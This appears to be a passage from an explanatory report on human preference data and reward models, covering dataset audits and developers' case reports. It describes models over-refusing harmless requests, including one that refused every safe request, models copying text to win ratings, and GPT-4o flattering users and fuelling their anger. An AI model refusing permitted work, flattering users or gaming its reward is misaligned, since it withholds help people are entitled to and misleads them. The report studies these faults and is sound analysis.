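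| Dataset | Attribute of the answer | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) | Share of pairs with the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 | 24% |
| Anthropic's data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| Anthropic's data | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
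| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 | 10% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 | 10% |

LMArena's visitors and Anthropic's raters have opposite preferences on refusals, so a developer who mixes the two datasets trains the reward model on contradictory choices. To test how much the LMArena votes matter, Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and the loser in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal attribute was strongest, then trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety part of a benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and other scores hardly changed. This is better evidence than a correlation because changing the choices on one attribute changed the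 reward in the expected direction.

The sustainability result shows how an attribute can affect reward by accident. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked, so raters were penalizing answers for going off topic. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of Community Alignment's raters describe themselves as being in the political center or on the left. A reward model could learn to penalize the subject itself, even when a user asks about it. The refusals of innocent prompts that mentioned minorities, which Chehbouni and colleagues traced to Anthropic's data, may have a similar cause.

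Averages can also hide disagreement among raters. Community Alignment's raters strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. A single reward model for all raters would favor lists even for that 18%.

### Length and errors that raters miss

Movva and colleagues hold length constant because many datasets show a preference for longer answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this bias among the common errors in preference data because longer answers look more helpful. Rater instructions can discourage it, as the HelpSteer2-Preference guide did, but that doesn't guarantee shorter answers after training.

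Wang and colleagues trained the same starting model in several ways and measured the average length of its answers. Direct preference optimization, which learns straight from raters' choices, shortened them from about 1,730 characters to about 1,500. Training against a reward model with the REINFORCE algorithm lengthened them to about 2,200. The choices alone don't seem to have favored length, so the increase probably came from something else, perhaps the helpfulness scores the team first trained the reward model on, or the strength of the optimization. REINFORCE raised the reward much further than the other reward-based method they tried, which produced answers of about 1,840 characters.

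Extra length can be useful. When asked how many times the letter *r* appears in "strawberry", the model trained with REINFORCE numbered the letters and counted correctly, while the other models gave shorter, wrong answers. It also did much better on a benchmark that corrects for length, although that benchmark uses a language model as its judge.

Errors are harder to find than length, because an auditor has to know which answer is right. The same textbook lists confidence bias, where raters prefer a fluent wrong answer, and recommends fact-checking and expert raters as remedies. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because their method's representation of an answer's meaning probably doesn't capture whether the answer is true. Their method can detect how sure an answer sounds. Uncertain or deflecting replies lost in Anthropic's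 data, and definite, unqualified answers gained 8 points on Reddit. Movva and colleagues worry that a model trained on Anthropic's comparisons would learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty, and cite earlier research in which such training made models more overconfident.

HelpSteer2-Preference shows a hint of the same problem. Its raters discussed how informative an answer was in 63.7% of their reasons and how truthful it was in 16.0%. The tomato answer with eight causes, one of them wrong, is very informative, and a rater who doesn't check the wrong one has good reason to prefer it.

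### The four cases in the data

The table matches these findings to the theory's four cases where the instructions are public. It uses only Anthropic's and Nvidia's data because LMArena's visitors and Reddit's users weren't following a rater guide.

| Case | Likely example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Named, and raters judge it | Correctness in HelpSteer2-Preference | 61% of reasons discuss correctness or completeness |
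| Named, but raters can't or don't judge it | Humility in Anthropic's data | Replies that express uncertainty or deflect are less likely to win |
| Unnamed, but raters judge it | Agreement with the user in Anthropic's helpfulness data | It is among the best predictors of raters' choices |
| Unnamed, and raters ignore it | Friendliness in HelpSteer2-Preference | 1.4% of reasons mention it |

The second row is less certain than it looks. Anthropic's expanded instructions asked for more humility on important or sensitive questions, but the attribute that Movva and colleagues found combines honest uncertainty with dodging the question. The instructions discouraged dodging, so raters may have penalized only that. A reward model would have to learn the difference from the same comparisons.

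The last row assumes that the raters' stated reasons are accurate. If raters favored friendly answers without saying so, friendliness belongs in the third row, and training should preserve or even increase it. If they ignored friendliness, the theory predicts that it will decline wherever it competes with correctness or brevity. Measuring the trained model's tone would settle which is true, but collecting more reasons from raters wouldn't.

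### What an audit can't find

An audit can find only attributes on which the two answers in a pair differ. For example, PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction to start conversations about values, but the replies they collected differed in different ways. PRISM's replies came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment had one model write four replies that reflected different values, and these differed in substance, such as whether they discussed social justice. Movva and colleagues recommend checking how the answers differ before paying anyone to compare them.

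An audit can also miss an attribute because its method can't represent it. Sharma and colleagues could find only the 23 attributes they had listed. Movva and colleagues didn't need a list, but they could still miss any attribute that their numerical representation of the answers leaves out, and their 32 units can't cover every rare one. Raters could therefore appear indifferent to accuracy only because the audit couldn't measure it.

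Some scores don't reflect any attribute of the response. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PRISM raters who scored the same exchange more than once. One rater scored an ordinary "Hello" and its polite reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a fifth of 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges, the same rater's scores differed by at least 15 points. The researchers classified most of the inconsistent scores for exactly identical exchanges as cases where the rater had no real preference. Such a rater would probably still give a reason if asked.

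Correlation also makes it harder to tell what raters wanted, but it matters less for predicting what a reward model will learn. Raters who dislike irrelevant answers may have nothing against sustainability, but the reward model gets only their choices, in which answers about sustainability lose. As Movva and colleagues note, a model can pick up an attribute even if it didn't cause raters' choices.

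Razeghi points out a limit of auditing preference datasets that better analysis can't remove. The datasets contain fixed answers, often from older models, while a deployed model writes its own. The more its answers differ from those in the dataset, the less can be learned about its behavior by auditing the dataset. This matters most for choices that shape a whole conversation. For example, when a user asks what is wrong with their tomato plants, a model might ask how often they water them, guess at a cause, or decline to advise without a photograph. The only way to measure how often it does each is to let it answer.

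## Case reports: unstated attributes that surfaced in trained models

A few developers have published accounts of faults in their own models and where they think the faults came from. Most of these accounts are OpenAI's. Several trace the fault to something the company had or hadn't told its raters.

### Copying as a shortcut to accuracy

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Raters from the data company Scale AI picked the best of four summaries, using a guide only a few lines long. Under the guide for Reddit posts, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense by itself, while a bad one included information that wasn't in the post.

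After training on 60,000 of these choices, the model had largely stopped summarizing and instead copied whole sentences, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. It was somewhat selective about which sentences it copied, skipping greetings such as "hi" at the top of a post. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news.

The model may have learned to copy because the guide penalized inaccuracy but had no rule about copying, and a copied sentence is nearly always accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of each before training. Versions of the model that paraphrased more were wrong far more often. The starting model also copied sometimes, so raters had a chance to reward copying.

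Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained summarization models that copied sentences from the article, and these copies easily beat human-written summaries. Even the first three sentences of the text, unaltered, beat the human-written summary 89% of the time. The researchers suspect that raters looked for copied sentences as a quick check on accuracy, since a rater who recognizes a sentence from the article knows it is accurate. If so, the guide had named the right attribute, but raters were judging an easier substitute for it. OpenAI had also asked for very fast turnaround because it was collecting ratings while the model trained, and this made quality control harder. The researchers write that they failed to detect the raters' habit and penalize it.

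If raters were following the guide faithfully, adding a line against copying might have been enough. If they were taking a shortcut because they were in a hurry, the line would have ruled out that shortcut but left them just as hurried. OpenAI's researchers seem to have worried more about the raters than the guide, since Stiennon and colleagues trained and screened raters more closely in the next summarization project. The six attributes they listed still did not include "in its own words."

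An accident in the 2019 project shows how strongly a single line of a rater guide can affect the reward. For a task about continuing stories cheerfully, raters were instructed to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. A coding error then reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty that kept the text natural, so the model still wrote fluently but produced the kind of text raters liked least. It quickly learned to write only sexually explicit continuations, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep while it trained, and they suggest letting any rater stop a training run, as Toyota's workers can stop a production line.

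### GPT-4 and the unclear boundary

InstructGPT's raters put helpfulness first, and the model accordingly usually follows the user's instructions, even if that could cause harm. Ouyang and colleagues call this perhaps the model's greatest limitation. When they told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early version of the model that gave general steps for making a bomb but refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI writes that such behaviors "can arise when instructions to labelers were underspecified". A rater without a rule for risky requests might reward a full answer to one question out of habit, because the rest of the job is about being helpful, and reward a refusal to the next out of caution. But OpenAI gives no data on what its raters did with such requests, so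 its explanation is a judgement.

As a remedy, OpenAI added a second source of reward. A copy of GPT-4 reads an answer together with a multiple-choice rubric that a person has written, and picks the option that fits. One sample rubric has 18 options. To fit option A, an answer must contain only an apology starting with "I" and a statement that the model can't help, without using "we", giving reasons or mentioning safety, laws or policies. OpenAI then rewarded refusals of harmful requests and answers to requests known to be safe.

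OpenAI also rewrote some of the existing comparison data that conflicted with the rubrics, and weighted the new reward heavily enough to overcome unwanted preferences in the reward model. The rubrics therefore partly corrected what the reward model had learned from earlier ratings. The released GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, though the two models differed in many other ways.

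The *GPT-4 Technical Report* reports another decline that OpenAI doesn't explain. Before the final stages of training, GPT-4's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, but afterwards the match was much worse. Most published guides don't tell raters to check whether an answer sounds as confident as it should, so this looks like a decline in an unstated attribute. The link to rater instructions is loose, however, because OpenAI measured the probability the model gave to each option, which raters never see.

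### Rule Based Rewards

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI argue that raters with vague instructions may fall back on personal biases, and that the trained model can then depart from its intended policy by becoming too cautious or judgmental.

In one experiment by Mu and colleagues, raters ranked answers to users who had written about harming themselves. Some raters favored answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Mu and colleagues don't report how many raters did this or what their instructions said. A phone number is concrete help, so preferring it was reasonable if the rater pictured an American user, but people tend to overlook whether a number works where the user lives until somebody points it out.

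Their remedy takes a written policy and turns it into a score:

1. The policy sorts requests into those the model should refuse flatly, those it should decline gently (such as a request for methods of self-harm), and those it should answer.
2. The researchers break good and bad behavior into 21 yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language".
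3. For each type of request, they mark which statements should be true. Encouraging the user to seek professional help is required when the model declines gently and undesirable when it refuses flatly.
4. A language model reads each answer and estimates the probability that each statement is true.
5. During training, a weighted sum of these probabilities is added to the ordinary reward model's score.

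total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is one of the probabilities or a combination of several, and each *w* is the weight on one φ. The researchers fitted the weights to about 6,700 prompts with four machine-written answers each, so that a better answer would score at least 1 point higher than a worse one. If the reward model gives a plain refusal 1.0 and a preachy refusal 1.4, the rules have to favor the plain refusal by at least 1.4 points. The reward model in the main experiment was trained only on comparisons for helpfulness, so its scores did not reliably favor one way of refusing over another.

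The researchers compared this with a model trained on human safety ratings and one trained without safety data. They judged the answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Safety training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules scored by a model | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

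F1 combines the two percentages, *a* and *b*, as 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*), so the score drops sharply if either is low. The model trained on human ratings lost points mainly by refusing harmless requests. For example, when it was asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, it apologized and said it couldn't assist.

F1 counts an unsafe answer and a needless refusal as equally bad. Moving from human ratings to rules cut needless refusals by 12.3 points and added 2.7 points of unsafe answers, so a developer who thinks an unsafe answer is more than about four and a half times as bad as a needless refusal should prefer the human ratings. The model without safety data scored higher on F1 than the one trained on human ratings, and only 1.3 points below the one trained with rules, which is not much more than the margin of error. But it did far worse on a public set of unsafe prompts,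 avoiding unsafe content 69% of the time, against 96% for the model trained with rules and nearly 100% for the one trained on human ratings.

The raters in this comparison knew the policy, had been labelling similar prompts for months, and had detailed guidelines for scoring from 1 to 7. The 97.1 and 91.7 are therefore results for two ways of applying a detailed policy, and they don't measure the effect of making vague instructions precise.

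### An instruction about what to collect

The first training run on those human ratings had gone even worse despite detailed guidelines, producing a model that refused every safe request in the evaluation.

Mu and colleagues traced this to the answers that raters had collected. Raters had to gather four diverse answers to each prompt and score them, but the instructions didn't say how often the answers to a safe request should include a refusal. Only about a third of the safe requests had one. Refusals therefore won comparisons in the data three times as often as they lost them, and the reward model scored them almost as highly as helpful answers, even though safety ratings made up only 1% of its data.

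The researchers then replaced one of the weaker answers to every safe request with a refusal, marked the refusal as a losing answer, and trained again. The new model, shown in the table above, no longer refused everything. This is the strongest causal evidence in any of these accounts, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the behavior changed with it.

Comparing guides by the attributes they name would reveal none of this. The guide described needless refusals as bad and, as far as anyone reports, raters agreed, but they had too few chances to record it. Similarly, in Anthropic's red-teaming data, the evasive answer was usually the safer of the two and rarely appeared in a comparison it should have lost.

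The rules avoid this problem because they penalize needless refusals whenever the model produces them during training. The list is also longer, but its 21 statements cover only four subjects (erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm), and most concern the form of a refusal. Mu and colleagues don't expect the method to work as well for qualities such as how good an essay is, where explicit rules are hard to write, and they suggest leaving those to human preferences.

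The policy in the paper now also rules out hotlines, since it says that an answer declining a request about self-harm should not provide resources. The researchers marked an answer with the US number as "less good" and one that mentioned mental health professionals in general as ideal. But the rule counts against any resource, so it would also remove the number from an answer to an American who needs it. The rule replaces the attribute that mattered, whether the resource would help this user, with one that a grader can check, whether the answer provides resources. The policy is only an illustration, and OpenAI's real one may handle this better.

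### Flattery and the thumbs-up button

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them into impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o on Monday.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety, agreement with its Model Spec and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together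 they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Weakening a signal can change which reply wins, even if no rater changes their mind. Suppose a user shares a weak poem. A frank reply scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, but the flattering reply scores 1.5 points higher on the thumbs signal.

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on thumbs signal | Lead of the frank reply |
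|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 |

In its accounts, OpenAI doesn't blame rater instructions for GPT-4o's sycophancy. Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down have no rating guide, and they are reacting to an answer about themselves. OpenAI doesn't say what its primary signal consists of, but if it includes comparisons by paid raters, as seems likely, those raters favored the frank reply. The Model Spec also already discouraged sycophancy. Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, thinks any use of thumbs-up data is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong, according to a comment in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

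Other data fits the idea that raters without a guide reward agreement more. *From Preference Data to Personalization* measured how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival, minus how often it was less so. The overall gap was 10.6 points for Anthropic's raters, 8.6 for visitors to the public voting site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 for Community Alignment, whose raters had a task about values. The datasets differed much more when a user had made a moral claim that the researchers' grader judged invalid, with gaps of 23.4 points for Chatbot Arena, 3.4 for Anthropic's raters and −2.3 for Community Alignment. The raters and the answers also differed between datasets, so these results can't be attributed to the instructions alone.

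Training can amplify a small bias that a model already has. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training towards high scores increases sycophancy when flattery is more common in a model's highest-scoring answers than in its answers overall. For example, flattery will increase if it appears in 20% of the starting model's answers but 35% of its highest-scoring ones.

OpenAI's required pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy. The update did well on the other tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, let behavior problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and give more weight to testers' impressions. Project Lily's instructions against sycophancy, which leaked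 a year later, suggest that the raters' guide came to address the problem too.

### How the list grows

Most of these incidents led to a new item for somebody to check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on updating the proxy gives some reason to expect this to work. In their social network example, the proxy rewards some of four equally important attributes. Final utility is 10 times the square root of the number rewarded, so it is 10 with one attribute, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. Utility starts at 16, so rewarding a third attribute turns a loss into a gain, but the fourth attribute still falls to zero.

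Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a guarantee that holds only if the designer notices a decline and reacts before the system has moved far. A more recent case shows what happens when the designer does not.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began putting goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward scored answers with creature words above answers to the same task without them. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The habit also spread to answers outside that personality, partly because OpenAI reused the model's own writing as training data.

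OpenAI doesn't say whether people or a model produced the Nerdy reward, so this case isn't evidence about rater instructions. It does show that a habit can reach the next model before developers find its cause. OpenAI first noticed the pattern in November, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The new model had the same habit, and OpenAI had to tell it not to mention goblins. The lasting fix was to remove a reward and filter the training data.

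New items can also cause faults. *From Preference Data to Personalization* tested this with a language model as the judge, using 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The researchers trained a small model on scoring guides that emphasized one of these values and compared it with the same model trained on guides that played the value down. After 1,000 steps, the emphasis had increased inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. An instruction to be warm, like the one in Project Lily's guide, could therefore encourage the behavior that the instruction against sycophancy is meant to prevent.

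The instruction against sycophancy may also have a drawback, since a model that resists pressure from users can end up resisting their good arguments. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports preliminary experiments on open models and warns that suppressing the user's influence can make a model less reliable unless it can still change its answer for good reasons.

Long lists are also hard to apply because people get tired and language models make mistakes. The smallest grader that Mu and colleagues tried judged their statements correctly 44% of the time, and the largest 94%.

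Putting an attribute on a list doesn't guarantee that the trained model will have it. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against their own makers' published rules, using prompts for each rule and a language model as judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules in 84% of tests, and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the rules for Google DeepMind's Sparrow in 64%. Many of the prompts were deliberately difficult, so everyday rates are probably higher. OpenAI's models did better than their competitors on a rule that a refusal should be a brief apology without preaching. That style is close to option A in the GPT-4 rubric and to the flat refusal that Mu and colleagues trained for. OpenAI has rewarded it since at least 2023, and its models seem to have kept it.

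A list of reasons to refuse is easier to complete than a list of everything that makes an answer good. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes one version of the spec as "comprehensive" on refusals, covering every reason the company intends for its models to refuse a request. For style, it gives a default of being warm, empathetic and helpful.

### Which failures get a report

Readers can see copied sentences, refused baseball questions, flattery and goblins in the text, so users complain about them and employees share examples. Nobody would complain in the same way if a model made its users slightly worse at writing over a year, or helped people send slightly unfair letters to their neighbors. Developers can't add an item for a failure they haven't noticed, so a list that they extend after each incident will fill up with attributes that are visible in a single answer.

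Finding even a visible failure can depend on luck. OpenAI included goblins in its first check because a safety researcher had happened to run into a few. GPT-4's loss of calibration is known because OpenAI could measure it.

The reports also leave out guides whose omissions did no harm. Every guide omits a great deal, and developers write about the omissions that embarrassed them, so the cases can't show how often an omission leads to a fault. They aren't a fair sample of developers either, because OpenAI has published most of them. That may reflect its willingness to explain itself more than anything about its models.

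Most of these case reports are weak evidence of cause, because developers looked for an explanation afterward, when many things had changed at once. OpenAI calls its account of GPT-4o an "early assessment" and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Vague instructions are also a convenient explanation, because a company can fix them in the next version and outsiders can't read the old ones to check. Ziegler and colleagues gave two explanations for the copying but couldn't tell which was right. Giving half the raters a guide with one extra line against copying would have helped to settle the question, but they didn't run that test.
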